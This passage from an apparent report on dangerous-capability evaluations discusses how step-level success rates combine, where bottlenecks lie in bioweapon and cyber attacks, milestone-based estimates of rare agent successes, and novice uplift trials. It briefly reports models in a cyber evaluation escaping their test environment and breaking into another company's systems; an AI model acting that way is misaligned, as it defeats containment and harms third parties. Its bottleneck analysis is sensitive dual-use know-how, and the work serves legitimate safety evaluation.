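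### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues found a similar problem in much simpler tasks. They asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, such as who wrote a book and when that author was born. The models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those where it answers both parts correctly.

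*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on newer models with a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic and translation. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but did not shrink between the two largest sizes. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions across languages and found that models failed up to 18% of the combined questions whose parts they had answered correctly.

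For these questions, the success rate on each part is 100% by definition, so the product and both bounds are also 100%. The models still fail because they must also combine the parts, which nobody tested separately. Models can fail in the same way at the untested transitions between the steps of an attack.

But the percentages should not be applied to hazardous activities, because most of the models in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests had to give the final answer straight away, while an agent or a person can write down the result of one step before starting the next. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes that in earlier studies such failures varied across subjects and settings.

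Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 sometimes gave the right final answer with no detectable sign that it had worked out the intermediate one. A step that people have to go through may not be necessary for a model, so a low score on that step would not always limit the model's success at the whole task.

### A constant rate of failure

METR's data on software tasks can be used to study how success rates fall as tasks get much longer. METR times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task.

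Ord's model is the product rule with each minute as a step. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The predicted success rate is the same whether evaluators treat an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Ord thought the model's good fit to METR's data suggested that long tasks consist of many sub-tasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

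The model also predicts that the time horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the one for 50%, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

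A constant failure rate over time fitted human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At that rate, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The rate fell for every model. If an agent succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate gives it a 0.4% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task, whereas a curve with the typical shape that Ord reports gives it about 9%.

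However, Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same falling curve, so the curve does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. This is the same effect as in the mixed-ability example, with easy and hard tasks in place of skilled and unskilled people. Ord had mentioned the possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. An agent that succeeds at half the tasks of a certain length may have an even chance at each, or it may always succeed at some and always fail at others. How often two runs of the same task both succeed helps distinguish these cases. Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. The results for each of the five strongest models in METR's older data suggested that failure rates rise.

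That finding disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those with estimated times. It also depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour.

The time a task takes humans may not track its difficulty for AI evenly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

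The reason the curve bends matters a great deal for predicting whether one particular attack will succeed, since that attack may be much easier or harder than the average task of its length. It doesn't matter for estimating the average success rate over many eight-hour tasks like METR's. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend to either go fine or go badly wrong, for reasons nobody can yet reliably predict.

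### Which direction of error to expect

For a group of human novices, multiplying the sub-task success rates probably gives too low an estimate of success at the whole task. Some people are more careful, better educated or more persistent than others, and those qualities help at most steps. People can also repeat a failed step if they notice the failure and have enough time and material. The estimate is more likely to be too high if the tests supplied good materials or a plan that novices would have to produce themselves. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested the same novices on several stages, so its data can be used to check the estimate.

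An AI agent that attempts the same attack many times is a different case, because its general ability doesn't vary between runs. Multiplying its step scores is therefore likely to overestimate its success at the whole attack when the tests supply clean starting points and the full run gives little feedback. It may underestimate that success when the agent can see that a step has failed and try again. If the scores are averages over many different targets, multiplying them may also underestimate the average success rate across those targets, because some targets are easy at every step.

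Evaluators can remove some of this uncertainty by giving every step to the same people, or running every step on the same targets, and recording which combinations of steps succeed. In the mixed-ability example, they could count the people who pass all three tests, about 74 in 1,000, without assuming that the steps are independent. They still wouldn't learn what happens when each person has to start step 2 with their own result from step 1.

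## What uneven difficulty across sub-tasks does to the estimate

When some steps of an activity are much harder than others, averaging the step scores can rank two models in the wrong order, even if the steps are independent.

Suppose an activity has three steps, and people without AI succeed at them 80%, 50% and 5% of the time. Their average score is 45%, and their chance of completing the activity is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2%. Evaluators then test two models, one that helps people with the two easier steps and one that helps only with the hardest.

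| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | Whole activity | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 2% | 1 |
| Model that helps with the easier steps | 100% | 90% | 5% | 65% | 4.5% | 2.25 |
| Model that helps with the hardest step | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 8% | 4 |

The model that helps with the easier steps raises the average score by 20 percentage points. The other raises it by only 5 but gives more uplift. A developer who used the average to decide which model needed stricter protections would choose the wrong one.

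### The most a step can contribute

Call the baseline success rates b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the rates with AI a₁, a₂ and a₃. If the steps are independent, the risk ratio for the whole activity is:

(a₁ × a₂ × a₃) ÷ (b₁ × b₂ × b₃) = (a₁ ÷ b₁) × (a₂ ÷ b₂) × (a₃ ÷ b₃)

The total risk ratio is therefore the product of the steps' risk ratios. For the model that helps with the easier steps, it is 1.25 × 1.8 × 1, or 2.25.

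No success rate can exceed 100%, so improving a step with baseline success rate p can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/p. In the example, the limits are 1.25 for the first step, 2 for the second and 20 for the third. A model that made the first two steps certain would raise the chance of completing the whole activity only from 2% to 5%, because easier steps have less room for improvement. An extra percentage point at the third step adds 16 times as much to that chance as an extra point at the first.

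The limit changes if the steps are not independent. If a model makes everyone succeed at one step and changes nothing else, everyone who can do the other steps completes the activity. Without the model, only some of them could also do this step. The highest possible risk ratio from improving this step alone is therefore 1 divided by the success rate without the model at this step among people who succeed at all the others.

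In the earlier example of a group with a few skilled people and many unskilled ones, the average success rate at each step was 18%, which suggests that perfecting one step could multiply overall success by at most 5.6. But perfecting the third step would multiply it by only 1.2, because 82% of the people who could do the other two steps could already do the third. In the group where half were good at computer work and half at laboratory work, the estimate is too low instead of too high. Each step had an average success rate of 50%, which suggests a limit of 2, but perfecting the laboratory work would raise overall success from 9% to 50%, a ratio of 5.6.

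*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same multiplication to production. Its model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product's expected value depends on the workers' skill at each task, multiplied together, so one bad mistake can ruin everyone else's good work. Skill at one task is therefore worth more when the other workers are better.

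The two models in the example show the same effect. Used alone, one adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of completing the activity and the other adds 6. Using both adds 16 points, raising the chance to 18%. Kremer also assumes that several mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, an assumption that doesn't hold for an attacker who can keep retrying a failed step.

### What each summary hides

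Evaluators who want a single number could report the average success rate across steps, the lowest rate, the product of the rates, or the number of steps with a rate above a chosen threshold.

| | Average | Lowest rate | Product | Steps at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 5% | 2% | 2 |
| Model that helps with the easier steps | 65% | 5% | 4.5% | 2 |
| Model that helps with the hardest step | 50% | 20% | 8% | 2 |

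The average doesn't show which steps improved. The lowest success rate ranks these two models correctly, but it doesn't reflect help with the other steps, so it can stay the same when a model more than doubles overall success. It also doesn't show how many steps are hard. If one step has a 20% success rate and two others always succeed, people complete the activity 20% of the time. If all three steps have a 20% rate, people complete it 0.8% of the time, though the lowest rate is 20% in both cases.

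With many steps, the lowest measured score is partly due to bad luck. If ten steps all have a true success rate of 50% and evaluators run 20 attempts at each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 33%.

The product is the only one of the four that estimates the chance of completing the activity, but small errors at a hard step can change it a lot. For example, a score of 5% from 20 attempts means one success. A second success would have doubled the product, and no successes would have made it zero.

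The product also doesn't show whether a single step is the obstacle. A product of 2% can come from one step that succeeds 2% of the time while the others always succeed, and a model that helps with that step could multiply overall success by up to 50. But six steps that each succeed 52% of the time also give a product of about 2%, and perfecting any one of them would less than double overall success.

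If models are scored by the number of steps they pass, the pass mark determines which one scores higher. At a pass mark of 60%, the model that helps with the easier steps passes two steps and the model that helps with the hardest step passes one. At 20%, the first model still passes two, but the second passes all three.

None of these summaries accounts for the order of the steps, which affects how long success takes. In a version of Kremer's model where workers do the tasks in sequence, firms put their most skilled workers on the last stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Suppose each step in the example takes a month, and anyone who fails a step notices and starts again from the beginning. A success then takes 110 months of work on average if the 5% step comes last, and about 55 if it comes first.

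Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing the success rate at every step, with and without the model, and the number of attempts behind each rate. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they need.

### Bottlenecks move

Once a model solves the hardest step, another step becomes the bottleneck. If a later model raised the third step in the example from 5% to 90%, people would complete the activity 36% of the time, and the second step would be the new bottleneck. Raising the second step from 50% to 90% would have added 1.6 percentage points to overall success before that change, but would add almost 29 after it. A model's ability at one step can therefore become much more dangerous even if its score on that step stays the same.

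People can also get past a bottleneck without AI, by learning the skill, buying what they need or hiring someone. Suppose an attacker recruits a specialist who succeeds at the third step 80% of the time. Their chance of completing the whole activity without AI is then 32%, and the model that helps with the easier steps raises it to 72%. The risk ratio is still 2.25, but the gain is 40 percentage points instead of 2.5. The other model adds nothing, because the specialist is already better at the third step than a person using that model.

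*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state or a well-equipped laboratory starts with many of the rungs, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. A model that can explain uranium enrichment, for example, does not provide centrifuges. CSIS therefore recommends that evaluators report what the attacker already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and which obstacles remain.

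A common objection to written tests of biological knowledge is that a model can't supply reagents or equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, replies that outsourcing and laboratory automation may make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people acquire them. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean a score on the questions has to be read alongside evidence about what people can buy.

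Written tests may also concentrate on steps where people already do well. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web, and most of the uplift came from saving time. When people can already find the information themselves, the 1/p limit is close to 1.

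Some written tasks are hard, though. Even expert virologists do poorly on the VCT, so a model has plenty of room to improve on their answers. But better answers matter only if poor troubleshooting is what stops people from making a virus.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In biology, much of the argument about bottlenecks concerns tacit knowledge. If the hardest step requires skills that nobody can put into words, a model that only gives advice may be unable to help with it.

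The historical case for this view comes from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University. She examined past weapons programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that gathering the right information and expertise did not guarantee success, which also depended on how people organised and managed the work. Secrecy was a further disadvantage because it made it harder for people to share what they knew.

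One example in Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions, and achieving production took five years.

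Ouagrham-Gormley expects AI-written instructions to leave out knowledge that the work requires. Scientists use some skills without being aware of them, so they can't write them down, and some knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when its members separate. Novices would also struggle to notice errors in a model's advice. She objects to assessments of a single stage because each stage needs different skills and a weapon can fail between stages.

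Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that reliance on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who had no scientific training and learned mainly from the internet, yet carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, reports that they consider his chemistry clearly more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

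Brent and McKelvey divided supposedly tacit skills into smaller abilities that someone could explain in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged their guidance accurate.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. According to the commentary, Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily express it, so it stops being tacit once a model puts it into words. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this leaves out skills that people can acquire only through practice or by working together.

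The evidence on both sides is also indirect. The Soviet factory had to produce a weapon in quantity, which is a different task from making a small amount of virus, and its staff had no AI model to answer questions as problems arose. The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes teach himself difficult technical work, but failed attempts rarely become case studies. Conversations with models can show that the models give good instructions, but not how often a novice would follow them successfully.

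The dispute matters more when the hands-on step is harder. Suppose that step has a baseline success rate of 5%. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that advice can't improve it, overall success stays at 5% or less even if a model perfects every other step. If Brent and McKelvey are right that advice can improve it, a model could multiply success at that step by up to 20, which is the 1/p limit.

Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with Brent and McKelvey that present assessments are inadequate. Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to follow a technology's effects through the entire process, while Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks built around the elements a project needs to succeed. Laboratory trials can test their disagreement more directly by giving novices a model and watching where they get stuck. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, molecular cloning was one of the steps where novices got stuck.

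### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

In cyber security, evaluators can use records of real attacks to help find the bottlenecks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to the attacker's final actions, such as stealing files.

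Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the phases that cost attackers the most. Ten security experts at Google estimated the work and money that a moderately skilled Google cyber specialist would need, without AI, to repeat each of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working time into dollars and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

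Weaponization (preparing the malicious software or other tools) was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19%. Based on the experts' estimates, there were 34 bottlenecks across all phases, an average of about 2.6 per attack.

Here too, costs vary widely around the averages. The final actions cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 excluding the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies compromised a widely used software product.

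Rodriguez and colleagues tested skills relevant to these bottlenecks with 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber evaluations. Because the challenges were not public, a model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some required the model to exploit a flaw in one machine, and others to avoid detection or reach a goal in a simulated network. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

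Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges (22%), including four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and related skills, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

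*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) adds that existing evaluations often neglect avoiding detection and keeping long-term access to a system, although AI may be particularly useful for both. An evaluator who tested only how well Gemini could exploit vulnerabilities would have missed the skills at which it did best.

The framework's bottlenecks are expensive steps, which are not always the steps where people are most likely to fail. Because costs add up and success rates multiply, helping with one step has a different maximum effect on total cost than on overall success. If a phase accounts for 36% of the cost and AI made it free, the attack would become at most 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times cheaper. To make an attack ten times cheaper, AI would have to remove 90% of its total cost, which usually means helping with several phases.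 By contrast, raising one step's success rate from 5% to 100% could raise overall success twentyfold.

Under the 10% rule, a phase whose cost stays the same can also become a bottleneck when AI makes another phase cheaper. Suppose three phases cost $60,000, $32,000 and $8,000. The $8,000 phase is not a bottleneck, because it accounts for only 8% of the total cost. If AI cuts the $60,000 phase to $10,000, the $8,000 phase accounts for 16% of the new total and becomes a bottleneck.

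The cost estimates are for a professional at Google, and a novice might get stuck at a phase that a professional would find easy. A single expert made the original estimates for six of the 13 attacks, although a second gave feedback. The challenges measured how often the model succeeded, not how much time or money it would save an attacker, so linking the scores to costs still requires judgement.

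Such a test can quickly become too easy. By November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a benchmark based on this framework, but none of 13 newer challenges from end to end.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 is weak evidence about what later models can do. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The score also doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro itself failed at the first step of each challenge or came close to finishing.

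## Estimating rare successes of AI agents from milestones

An agent that never succeeds in a test may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed too rarely for the test to show it. If an agent completes a task in one of every 1,000 runs on average, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will all fail. That success rate may still matter, because an attacker who runs the agent 5,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one success.

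*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate such low success rates without thousands of complete runs. The milestone method splits the task into stages and measures how often the agent gets through each one. If the agent can't get through a stage, evaluators can use expert best-of-N, in which a person guides the agent and evaluators base the estimate on how much help that person gave.

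### The milestone method

Evaluators choose milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They run the agent from the beginning many times and count how often it reaches the first milestone. They then start new runs with the first milestone already complete, count how often the agent reaches the second, and repeat this for each remaining milestone. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the success rates at each stage, as in the chain rule of probability.

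Suppose a task has three stages and the agent's true success rate at each is 10%, so it completes the task on average once in 1,000 runs. With 100 runs per stage, evaluators might see 12, 9 and 10 successes, which gives an estimate of 0.12 × 0.09 × 0.10, or 0.108%. The typical error of such an estimate is about half the true rate. With 100 complete runs, the typical error is about three times the true rate, and the estimate can only be a whole-number percentage. The 300 short runs may use little more compute than the 100 complete ones, since each covers only part of the task.

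The estimate depends on where the agent starts each later stage. Phuong and colleagues started it from a correct solution written by a person. Evaluators can instead start it from a randomly chosen successful run of its own at the previous stage, with any flaws the milestone check missed left in place. This comes closer to measuring the conditional success rates that the chain rule requires.

### When every run fails

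If the agent fails every run at some stage, the estimate is zero, which is too confident. Phuong and colleagues therefore also calculated an upper bound. They treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at each stage, updated this with the test results, and reported a value that the whole task's success rate had only a 2.5% chance of exceeding.

In a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. The reported bound on the success rate for the full task was below 1 in 2,700. If one of these models had instead failed 40 complete runs, the same kind of calculation would give a bound of about 1 in 12. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the agent must get past four separate obstacles. The average success rate assumed before any testing also depends on how evaluators divide the task.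 It is 1 in 16 with four milestones and 1 in 256 if the same task is divided into eight.

A bound for one run also doesn't limit the risk from many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same record of 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They counted each try at one milestone as an attempt and used a confidence level of 97.5%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already reached. The second limit is lower because the agent then needs any four successes, rather than four in a row.

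Both limits assume that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that its chance of success in real use is never higher than in the prepared tests, whatever has happened earlier. The test can't check either assumption, and an agent that learns from its failures could violate the second.

### Expert best-of-N

In expert best-of-N, the agent proposes N next actions at each step. Evaluators sort the proposals by the probability the model assigned them, from highest to lowest, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries out that action and then proposes N more.

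If the expert picks the proposal in position i, the estimate for that step is 1 ÷ (i × (i + 1)). The estimate is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These fractions add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as assumed probabilities. If the expert picks the first proposal at step 1, the third at step 2 and the second at step 3, the estimate for the whole task is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

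Phuong and colleagues measured the help in bits, where each extra bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. Picking the first proposal counts as one bit, and the three choices in the example total about 7.2 bits.

The formula counts one bit of expert help even for a trivial step. If all the proposals at a step would work, the agent doesn't need the expert, but the formula still halves its estimated chance of success. For an agent that would always succeed, ten such steps reduce the estimate to less than 1 in 1,000.

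### Testing the estimates against complete runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten harmless tasks with two to eight milestones each. The tasks involved programming, logic and arithmetic, and agents had to use the result of one stage in the next. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

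Højmark and colleagues ran each task 100 times from start to finish, then ran each milestone 100 times, starting from the agent's own successful runs at the previous one. They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the correct answer at every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. For expert best-of-N, they used three guided runs per task with 16 proposals at each step.

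| Task | Correct final answer | Every milestone also correct | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon arithmetic | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci arithmetic | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Debugging a script | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence scripts | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
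| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volumes | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Food sales data | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates matched the strict results well, and only one strict result fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. But the estimates were lower than the rate of correct final answers on all ten tasks, and on seven that rate was above the interval. It was between one and two times the estimate for most tasks, but about 30 times the estimate for the hardest.

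Højmark and colleagues explain that a list of milestones describes only some of the ways to complete a task. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 runs that reached the right final answer had not submitted every milestone correctly and in order. An agent can do the steps in a different order, guess an intermediate answer or use a method the evaluators did not expect. In one arithmetic problem, the agent worked in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. These differences wouldn't matter to an attacker as long as the agent completed the task.

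On the hardest task, the estimate depended on the solution used to start the second stage. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions seemed poor. The agent did badly when it continued from them, which gave an estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate was between these estimates, at 1% under strict grading and 3% under outcome grading. This was the only task in the experiment where success was rare, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the rare successes that the methods are meant to estimate.

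Expert best-of-N did much worse, with estimates that were too low on every task and hardly correlated with the actual success rates. On the repeated doubling task, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what the formula gives when an expert accepts the first proposal eight times in a row. No conversion table can fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task eventually gives it the same number of bits as a hard one.

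The success rates of the models in both papers are useful only as a check on the methods, because those models are now far behind the best agents. Newer agents can probably find more ways around a fixed list of milestones, so the main cause of the underestimate may matter more for them. When a developer wants to rule out a dangerous capability, underestimating an agent's success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

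### Better ways to estimate rare events

Statisticians already have a correct way to do what expert best-of-N attempts, called importance sampling. They draw samples from a process that produces the rare event more often, then multiply each sample by a weight:

probability under the original process ÷ probability under the process that produced the sample

When nearly every proposal for a step would work, the step's weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N caps it at 1/2. Højmark and colleagues also tried having the expert count what share of the proposals would make progress, and used that share as the estimate for the step. This gave 98% for repeated doubling, but only 24% for the freon task, where 91% of the final answers were correct.

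*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models. It samples from a process in which failures are more common, then weights the samples to correct for this. Researchers can work out the correct weights because they can calculate the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. This is much harder when a human expert does the choosing. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the second process rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, because the sample will then contain either no examples of it or a few with very large weights.

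*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of adaptive multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics that resembles the milestone method. Researchers start many runs, replace those furthest from the rare event with copies of the others, and continue, recording the share that survives each round. The runs determine the intermediate levels, so researchers don't have to specify the steps in advance. But they still need a score for how close a run is to the event, which is hard to define for an agent that could reach its goal in several very different ways.

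Estimating success from separate steps should work best when the steps are alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the success rate per step from a random sample of steps before running all million. The task was a puzzle about moving disks, and the error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. The stages of a cyber attack or a laboratory project differ far more from one another.

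### Isolated tests and progress inside complete runs

Evaluators can test an agent on a sub-task in two ways. In an isolated test, they start the agent at the beginning of the sub-task with everything it needs. In a full run, they let the agent attempt the whole activity and record which milestones it reaches. Both methods can produce a result such as "the agent passed milestone 3 in 40% of runs", but only a full run requires the agent to use the results of its own earlier steps.

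*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 98 programming milestones taken from the history of seven software projects. Agents had to build on their own code, and bugs from early milestones spread to later ones. The best overall score was 38%, for Claude Opus 4.6, while Deng and colleagues put scores on isolated tasks at over 80%. The gap is consistent with errors carrying forward, but it measures that effect only if the tasks in both settings are equally hard.

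Complete runs provide little evidence about late steps if the agent rarely reaches them. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security test in which the agent had to reuse something it had set up earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed before there was anything to reuse, which made it appear to be bad at the reuse step.

Progress within complete runs correlates with final success, at least on ordinary websites. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) trained one model to divide a web task into sub-goals and another to carry them out. The system was run four times on 154 tasks, such as shopping and managing software projects, and succeeded 37.2% of the time. Another model, GPT-5.2-Codex, used the actions and screenshots from each run to judge which sub-goals the system had completed. Mondal and Wang took this type of analysis from *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon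 LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), which used milestones to guide and train web agents.

Runs that completed a larger share of their sub-goals succeeded more often. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had completed the larger share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.516. Tau is probably below 1 partly because of ties in the outcome, since every run either succeeds or fails.

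Mondal and Wang didn't test sub-goals in isolation, so this result doesn't show that isolated tests predict success at a whole task. The system started each sub-goal from wherever its earlier actions had left it. Some of the correlation is also built in, because completing the last sub-goal often means completing the task. Differences in difficulty between tasks probably contribute too, because the system is more likely to achieve both the sub-goals and the final result on an easy task. It succeeded on 60.5% of Reddit tasks but only 12.5% of map tasks.

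Evaluators also can't use a correlation within one system's runs to predict how much more often a new model will finish the task if it scores higher on the parts. To find out, they would have to check predictions from separate tests against complete runs. Everitt and colleagues did this with simulated blocks, and Højmark and colleagues did it with ten small tasks, but neither experiment involved a hazardous activity.

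## From a model's answers to what a person can do with them

When a model can only give advice, its score measures just one part of what has to go right. The person using it also has to ask a question the model can answer, notice when the answer is wrong, choose between conflicting answers, and then do the work. A test that puts questions straight to the model measures none of these steps.

Suppose a novice's cell cultures keep dying. An expert who turned this into a test question would describe the experiment and include the detail that explains the problem. The novice may not know that the detail matters and may leave it out when asking the model for help. A model that would answer the test question correctly could then give the novice useless advice.

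### What model-only scores measure

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cover practical virology problems and use images as well as text. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out exactly the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000, so luck contributes little to a high score. But the test-taker only has to judge explanations that an expert has already written, whereas a person at a laboratory bench has to think of them.

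Götting and colleagues, who introduced the VCT in 2025, found that OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, compared with 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for experts. It scored far higher than the experts but still got more than two in five questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell which ones.

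Models passed experts on easier question sets earlier. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared models with experts on several of these sets. Epoch AI used Justen's data to show that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but had clearly overtaken them by mid-2025. Some of these sets test general biology knowledge, and others contain questions about research papers. The VCT is closer to laboratory work, which is one reason its results attracted more attention.

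These comparisons measure a model's knowledge, but uplift depends on what a novice would use without the model. Anthropic therefore also runs trials that compare how well people do with the model and with the internet.

### When checking makes things worse

Suppose a model is right with probability m. The user rejects a share r of its correct answers, and replaces a share c of its wrong answers with correct ones. The user's chance of ending up with the correct answer is:

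m × (1 − r) + (1 − m) × c

This is higher than m only if (1 − m) × c is greater than m × r. If the model is right 50% of the time and the user rejects 5% of its correct answers, the user must fix more than 5% of its mistakes to be more accurate than the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, the user must fix more than 45% of its mistakes. As models improve, a user's corrections become more likely to reduce accuracy, unless the user's judgement improves too.

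The formula also assumes that the user asks as good a question as the test does. A vague question lowers m itself.

### Novices with models on biology questions

Zhang and colleagues measured how well people do on tests like these when they use models. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

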